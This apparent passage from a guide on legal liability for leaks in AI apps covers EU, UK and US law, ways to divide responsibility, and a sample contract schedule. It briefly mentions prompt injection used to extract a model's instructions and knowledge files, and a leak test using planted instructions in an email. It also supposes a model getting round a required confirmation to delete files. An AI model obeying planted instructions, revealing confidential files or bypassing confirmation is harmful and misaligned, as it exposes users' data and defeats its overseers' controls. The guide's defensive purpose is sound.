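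The provider would have a defence if it proved that the app's design caused the defect. This defence might well succeed if the builder had let the model delete files without asking anyone. It would be harder to prove if the builder had required confirmation and the model found a way around it.

Contracts can still affect claims between the companies. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree not to seek to recover compensation from that company. This could protect the maker of a small document-reading tool, but OpenAI is too big to qualify.

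If a company is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or an authorised representative in the EU. An app directory may be liable if it makes consumers believe that it supplies the app itself and fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial app is still liable for defects in that software.

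The directive also covers some companies that the GDPR does not. A firm that writes database software but never handles the personal data stored in it is neither a controller nor a processor of that data. If a defect in the software led to an injury, the victim could sue the firm directly.

National parliaments have to turn the directive into law, and not all of them have. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian user may have to wait for the national law. Great Britain keeps its own law from 1987, which doesn't clearly cover standalone software.

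### The liability law the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law to help people sue over AI. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal, which would have let courts presume a causal link in some claims about damage from AI systems and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk ones. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission had already announced it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October 2025.

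People whose chats leaked from a database lost little when the law was withdrawn. They don't have to explain how a model works, and the GDPR already makes the controller prove that its security was adequate. The law might have helped more when a model itself caused the leak, for example by sending a company's secrets to a stranger. The company can't use the GDPR, so it would have to prove that somebody was at fault.

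Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over reviving AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by their withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. Their discussion includes how to assign responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain.

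### Claims in the United States

US federal courts hear a claim for damages only if the person suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court because nobody outside the agency had seen the false matches in their files.

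A user's chance of compensation after an app leaks may depend largely on whether someone copied that user's messages. The researcher who found Chat & Ask AI's open database copied messages from only a small fraction of the users exposed. The other users would have a harder case in federal court unless they could show that somebody else had taken their messages. Even the users whose messages the researcher copied would have to explain how that harmed them. Federal appeals courts differ on how much risk of future misuse is enough to sue. State courts set their own rules, and some are more generous to people who sue.

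California law sets fixed sums for certain breaches, so courts don't have to measure distress. If someone steals specific kinds of unencrypted data because a business failed to take reasonable security measures, each affected consumer can claim between $107 and $799, or the actual loss if that is higher. For 8,000 Californians, that comes to between $856,000 and about $6.4 million. Consumers must usually give the business 30 days to fix the problem before claiming the fixed sums.

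The right covers only certain combinations of data, such as a name with medical information, or an email address with the password for the account. It would usually not cover a leaked chat about rent arrears. The builder in the €4 million example might also be too small for the law to apply, and a consumer who accepted an arbitration clause may not be able to join a class action.

### Claims over business secrets

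The letting agency needs a different claim for the leak of its discounted fee, and breach of contract is usually the most practical. If the software firm promised to keep the agency's information confidential and then left the database open, the agency can claim its foreseeable losses. For example, if five other landlords who each collect £1,500 a month in rent see the discount and demand the same cut, from 12% to 8%, the agency loses £3,600 a year by agreeing.

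Unlike the tenants, the agency signed the contract with the firm, so it is normally bound by the contract's liability cap. The firm can then claim from its own supplier, subject to another cap. The landlord who received the discount has no contract with the firm and would probably have to claim from the agency first.

Trade secrets law works best against someone who took the information or knowingly used it. EU and UK law prohibits obtaining a trade secret by unauthorised access, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence. A competitor that buys the stolen price list can also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the list was stolen. A court can order the competitor to stop using the list and to pay damages, but it can't undo the disclosure of the fee to the five landlords.

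A company that merely failed to prevent a data theft is harder to sue successfully. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued the owner of Currys PC World after hackers attacked its systems. The High Court in London threw out his claim for breach of confidence because the retailer hadn't disclosed or misused the information itself. That case concerned personal data, but the same reasoning would make it difficult to sue a careless app builder for misusing a business secret.

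The owner also has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. US law has a similar requirement. A price list in a private assistant could qualify if only named employees had access and the provider had agreed to keep the contents confidential. The same list in a public GPT's knowledge files probably wouldn't, because researchers have been publishing ways to extract such files since 2023 and OpenAI's terms let users copy material that appears in the answers.

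An instruction telling the model never to reveal the file would be weak evidence of care, because many GPTs have failed to follow such instructions. Restricting access would be stronger evidence. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a rival, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using prompt injection to extract its model's instructions. OpenEvidence could at least cite its registration check for medical professionals. A builder that opened the assistant to everyone would have to explain what steps it took to keep the price list secret before uploading it.

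## Choosing a fair division and writing it down before a leak

Courts and regulators divide responsibility after a leak. The companies can settle much of it beforehand, at least among themselves, but first they need a view of what would be fair. Five rules compete:

- Responsibility follows control of the system that leaked.
- It falls on whoever could have prevented the leak most cheaply.
- The company that deals with the people harmed pays them first, then recovers the money from the others.
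- The platform acts as gatekeeper and answers for the apps it lets in.
- Every company in the chain is liable for the whole loss.

### Responsibility follows control

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that an AI product's behaviour results from the work of several companies, and that usually none of them controls the whole chain. Each should therefore be responsible for the part it controls, and a company that only supplies a supporting service may have little responsibility. If the law instead held the letting agency responsible for how OpenAI trained its model, the agency couldn't comply and OpenAI would have no legal reason to change anything.

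The rule works well only when the parties know who had the data and where it leaked. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers. The software firm knows its router and may know which hosts the router uses, but it doesn't know that the router forwards some traffic to a marketplace.

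Later work tries to make the rule more precise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers that run it to the records of what it did, and would make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. Naming a downstream company as the system's owner wouldn't make that company responsible for layers it can't control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) would also consider what each company knew, how much it contributed to the risk and whether it could have prevented the harm. The business that uses the AI would still be the main one answerable to its regulator. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such businesses, funded that research and has also helped fund Cobbe and Singh's research group.

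Blame should depend on knowledge as well as control, because a company can control a setting without understanding its effect. For example, a builder can switch Code Interpreter off, but if the tool has a hidden fault, the platform should bear most of the blame until it warns builders.

### The cheapest prevention

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls that book the most important of the past fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for harm outside contracts. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) explains that, apart from doing justice, Calabresi wanted tort law to minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and administration. If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply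 has to pay for it, that party has a reason to prevent the next one.

The company that can prevent a leak most cheaply isn't always the one in control. Suppose 10,000 app builders would each have to spend £100 to check their database rules, or £1 million in all, while Google could build an automatic warning for £200,000. Each builder controls its own rules, but Google could more cheaply prevent any fault the warning would catch, though the builders would still have to find the rest.

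Schäfer and Schönenberger also describe a test under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the drafting app's database names 1,500 tenants, and a leak would cost £500 for each, or £750,000 in total. Even if strangers had only a 1% chance of finding the open database in a year, the expected loss would be £7,500. A software firm that saved £300 by not testing its access rules would clearly be negligent.

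Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, raise a serious objection to making the cheaper preventer liable when either of two parties could prevent an accident alone. In a simplified example, leaks would cost £10,000 a year on average, and the builder and the platform could each prevent them for about £6,000 a year. Neither knows the other's exact cost, so each sees a 50% chance that a court will name the other as the cheaper preventer. Each expects to lose £5,000 by doing nothing, which is less than £6,000, so neither acts. They call this a "tragedy of common safety". They argue that fines work better because a company that breaks a rule of conduct pays even if no accident follows, though they assume an ideal regulator.

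Their argument is about parties who can't negotiate in time, such as two drivers about to collide. A builder and its supplier already have a contract, so they can use it to name which of them must act, or to require precautions from both if one party's aren't enough, as with prompt injection.

### Who pays the people harmed

Few tenants could work out which of five companies leaked their arrears. If the letting agency has to compensate them first, they don't need to find out. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of research on making one party pay for another's wrongs, reports a similar argument for making employers pay for employees' mistakes. An outsider may struggle to identify the employee at fault, while the employer can find and discipline that person. Likewise, the agency can ask the software firm for its logs, and the firm can ask its suppliers.

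The weakness is that the agency may pay hundreds of tenants and then run into a liability cap or an insolvent supplier.

Making every company liable protects the tenants if one company can't pay. Product liability already works this way, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that it is hard to prove each company's share when one supplied the training data, another trained the model, a third adapted it and a fourth put it to use. The paper proposes drawing on US law on contaminated land, so that each contributor would owe a share unless it proved otherwise. A company that routes prompts would then have a reason to record where it sent each one, because it would need those records to reduce its share.

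The same paper cites a vaccine injury fund that pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, with no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could compensate people when nobody can trace a leak, though someone would have to decide which companies pay into it.

There is also an argument against exempting any company from liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard result from the economics of accidents: if several companies can each reduce a harm, one that faces no liability will spend too little on preventing it.

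### The platform as gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold private parties liable if they can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. An app store can refuse to list an app, and a model provider can cut off a builder's API key. But in a later survey, Kraakman notes that gatekeeping depends largely on whether wrongdoers can go elsewhere. A builder that Apple rejects can still offer its app on the web, and one that loses access to a model can often switch to another within a day. Gatekeeping should therefore work better against careless builders than dishonest ones, because a careless builder would usually rather fix its database than leave Apple's store.

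Banks, law firms and accountants are supposed to act as gatekeepers who stop their clients' wrongdoing, but they depend on those clients for income and may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongs (Tuch, 2017, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*). A model provider that earns money from every prompt has the same conflict of interest.

This doesn't justify exempting platforms altogether. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) challenges the economic case for platforms' legal immunity in the US, which rests partly on speculation that market pressure will make platforms police bad actors. The inaccurate privacy labels in Apple's and Google's stores suggest that market pressure often isn't enough.

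### Three objections to making large companies pay

If the provider is liable for leaks, small builders may not be able to afford the higher fees. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI provider and the firms that build on its technology. In one comparison, making the provider liable changes neither safety spending nor profits, because the provider passes the cost on in higher access fees. Suppose one builder in 10,000 each year leaves its provider with a bill of €3.7 million. Divided evenly, that adds €370 a year to each builder's fees. A large company would hardly notice, but a hobbyist who pays €240 a year would then pay €610. The provider could instead charge according to how many people's data an app stores, which would also reward builders for storing less.

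Making a rich provider liable may also protect careless builders. Kraakman's survey supports making a solvent party pay for an insolvent one when it can monitor the other's conduct. If it can't, making it liable is unlikely to reduce accidents and may increase them, because the careless party expects to pay less. OpenAI can't inspect a builder's database, so making it pay for a leak there would do little to improve safety. It has a better chance of spotting a stolen API key, because it can see unusual traffic.

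The objection about privacy is harder to answer. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), a paper by the US digital rights group CDT, warns that gatekeeping duties force online services to monitor their users. A model provider facing liability for leaked prompts might store and read more prompts to protect itself, which would give thieves more to steal.

But according to Kraakman's survey, liability may also discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing if what it finds could increase that liability. Reed and colleagues also note that a company that monitors very little can plead ignorance. A contract can reduce both problems by requiring only tests that use invented data, and by lowering what a company owes if it finds and promptly reports its own fault. The reduction shouldn't be so large that careless companies could leave leaks unfixed and still pay almost nothing.

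### Testing the rules on three leaks

Suppose the builder of a wrapper app leaves its database open, as Codeway did. The builder controlled the access rules, could have fixed them easily and deals with the users, so most of the rules for dividing responsibility assign it to the builder. They differ mainly on who should pay if the builder can't.

Suppose a personnel manager builds a hosted assistant to answer questions about holidays, uploads a file that includes salaries and sickness records, and shares the assistant with 200 employees. One of them asks what a colleague earns, and the model answers. The employer is the builder here, and could have deleted two columns before uploading the file. If the leak had instead come from a faulty access check on the platform, the platform would be responsible under both the control and the cheapest-prevention rules, though employees would still turn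 to their employer first.

In the drafting app's leak, the software firm marks its prompts for no retention, but the router logs them anyway and an intruder copies the log. The router could have prevented this by not keeping the log. The firm chose the router but couldn't see the log. The tenants know only the letting agency. If the agency pays them, it has to claim the money back from the firm, and the firm from the router. If the router's terms cap its liability at £1,200, the firm or the agency will bear nearly all the loss.

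| Rule | Wrapper app's open database | Personnel file in a hosted assistant | Router's forbidden log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | App builder | Employer; host platform if its access check failed | Router |
| Cheapest prevention | App builder; database supplier for faults a warning would catch | Employer; host platform if its access check failed | Router |
| Company facing the people harmed pays first | App builder | Employer | Letting agency, which then claims from the software firm |
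| Gatekeeper | App store | Host platform | Software firm, which can refuse to use the router |
| Everyone liable | Builder, database supplier, model provider and app store | Employer and host platform | Agency, software firm, router and model host |
| **Where the rules agree** | Builder should have secured the database | Employer should have removed the records | Router should have obeyed the flag |
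| **Where they differ** | Who pays if the builder can't | Whether the platform should check uploads | Who pays before the router does, and who bears the loss above its cap |

The rules are much more consistent about prevention than about payment, so it makes sense for a contract to assign prevention to whoever controls each system, and to deal separately with who pays first and how that company gets its money back.

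### Drawing up the schedule

The companies can record their division in a schedule, a table that forms part of the contract. The software firm should start with a row for each operation on the data, including backups, error reports and deletion. It can find these operations by sending a message about an invented tenant through the app and tracing every copy. The firm is unlikely to find a ready-made list. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research on which organisations supply which others as relatively underdeveloped.

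Each row of the schedule should name one company to prevent a leak, one to detect it, one to report it and one to pay for it. Others can help, but their tasks should be listed separately. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model providers usually have more technical expertise, while the companies that build and use a system know its context better. So the provider should supply facts about retention and known weaknesses, and the letting agency should list what its staff will paste in.

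A large provider won't negotiate a schedule with every small builder, but it can publish a completed row for each of its services, name a contact for security reports and announce changes before they take effect. Regulators can encourage this. Reed and colleagues describe UK financial rules that require firms to ensure their outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access for audits. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. A similar rule for AI apps would help builders without bargaining power.

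The companies should then remove any data on the list that they don't need. If the drafting app keeps chats indefinitely, its database may name 1,500 tenants. If it deletes chats after 90 days, perhaps 300 tenants will remain, and at £500 per tenant the possible compensation falls from £750,000 to £150,000.

Logs need more than one retention period. A record of who opened which file, without the contents, may be useful if someone discovers a leak a year later, but a copy of every prompt is much more dangerous to keep. The firm could keep access records for 12 months and message text for no more than 90 days.

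Before launch, the firm should put the invented tenant's details in a chat, the rent ledger and any knowledge file. A tester should then try to get them out by opening the chat from another account, asking the model for the file, sending the app an email with planted instructions and recording the browser's traffic. The tester should also delete the chat and check that it has gone from every place where the schedule requires deletion. The firm should fix any leak before launching the app, and keep the dated results as evidence of care.

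The schedule should set notice periods in hours and define when each one starts. If the model provider has 48 hours, the software firm 12 and the agency 72, the regulator may not hear about a leak until 132 hours, or five and a half days, after the provider discovers it. Each period should start when a company has good reason to suspect a leak. If it starts only when the company "confirms" one, a slow investigation can delay notice to everyone else.

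### A completed schedule for the drafting app

In this sample, the software firm pays Anthropic £200 a month for a Claude model with no 30-day retention requirement. The firm's £1 million limit applies to all the rows combined.

| Data operation | Prevents a leak | Detects it | Reports it | Pays, between the companies | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff sign in | Agency, by closing former employees' accounts | Firm, through sign-in alerts | Firm phones agency within 24 hours | Agency | Sign-in records for 12 months |
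| App saves chats | Firm, through access rules | Firm, through a weekly test with two accounts | Firm phones agency within 24 hours | Firm, up to £1 million | 90 days |
| Claude writes the letter | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic tells firm within 48 hours; firm phones agency within 12 more | Anthropic, up to £2,400; firm pays the rest, up to £1 million | No routine storage; flagged conversations for up to two years |
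| App reads the rent ledger | Firm, by limiting each request to one tenant | Firm, from connector records | Firm phones agency within 24 hours | Firm, up to £1 million | Connector records for 12 months, without contents |
| App emails the letter | Firm, by allowing only the address on the tenant's record | Agency, from complaints | Agency phones firm within 24 hours | Firm; agency if the address on record was wrong | 90 days |
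| Browser loads the chat page | Firm, by allowing no outside scripts | Firm, through a monthly traffic test | Firm phones agency within 24 hours | Firm, up to £1 million | No copies at outside companies |

The firm is most exposed in the row for Claude. It has promised the agency up to £1 million for a leak from Anthropic's systems, which it can't secure, and it can normally recover only £2,400. The firm might accept this risk to win the agency's business. It could also ask the agency to accept a lower limit for such leaks, or replace tenants' names with codes before sending data to Claude.

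### Matching promises to insurance

An indemnity is worth only what the company that gives it can pay. If a leak exposed the data of 1,500 tenants and each received £500, a £1 million insurance policy would leave £250,000 for lawyers, investigators and letters to the tenants, all of which may count towards the same limit. A promise to pay £5 million would look better in the contract, but a small firm with £1 million of cover would probably go bankrupt before paying the agency the rest.

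The firm should show its insurer the completed schedule before signing. It needs cover for other people's claims as well as its own costs, and should ask whether the policy covers leaks at suppliers, lost business secrets and losses involving AI. Many liability policies exclude liability that a company has only because it accepted it in a contract, which could include the firm's promise to pay for a leak at Anthropic. The law may also prevent the insurer from paying a regulator's fine.

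Many cyber and professional liability policies cover claims made while the policy is running, even if the mistake happened earlier, but not claims made after it ends. A firm that closes the app and cancels its insurance may therefore have no cover when tenants sue a year later. The agency should require cover for an agreed period after the contract ends, and ask for proof each year.

An insured firm can still have reason to be careful. It might have to pay the first £10,000 of any loss itself, and an insurer can charge more if the firm doesn't test its database. Insurers may also require measures such as multi-factor authentication. If the firm falsely claims to have them, the insurer may refuse to pay, and then the agency's indemnity is worth very little.

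### Reviewing it after a model change

The software firm should assign someone to review the schedule whenever it changes its model, host, router or retention settings. If the firm moves to Claude Fable 5.2, for example, "no routine storage" changes to 30 days of storage. The firm should tell the agency before the switch, repeat the leak tests and check the insurance.

A new model may also respond differently to planted instructions, even if the firm hasn't changed its own code. If the provider updates a model under the same name, the firm may not know it needs to test again. It should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one and arrange to receive the provider's change notices.

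### Common drafting failures

The most common clause, "Each party shall comply with data protection law," may also be the least useful, because the companies already had to comply and the clause doesn't assign anyone to check the database.

Another mistake is to make two companies jointly responsible for the same task without dividing it. If the firm and its contractor must both "ensure" that a storage bucket is private, each may assume the other has tested it. It is better for the contractor to set the access rules and the firm to test them by a fixed date.

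A contract can also give a duty to someone who can't perform it. The letting agency, for example, can't secure a database it has no access to. An employee who clicks "approve" is a poor safeguard if the screen doesn't show what the app will send or to whom. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticises current liability rules for exposing the person who approves the last step but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

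Some contracts contain an indemnity in one clause and a liability cap in another without stating whether the cap applies to the indemnity. With a £1 million indemnity and a £2,400 cap, that omission could leave £997,600 in dispute. A notice clause limited to personal data doesn't cover a leak of the landlord's discounted fee, so the clause in the drafting app's contract should include business secrets too, with the same deadline and phone number.
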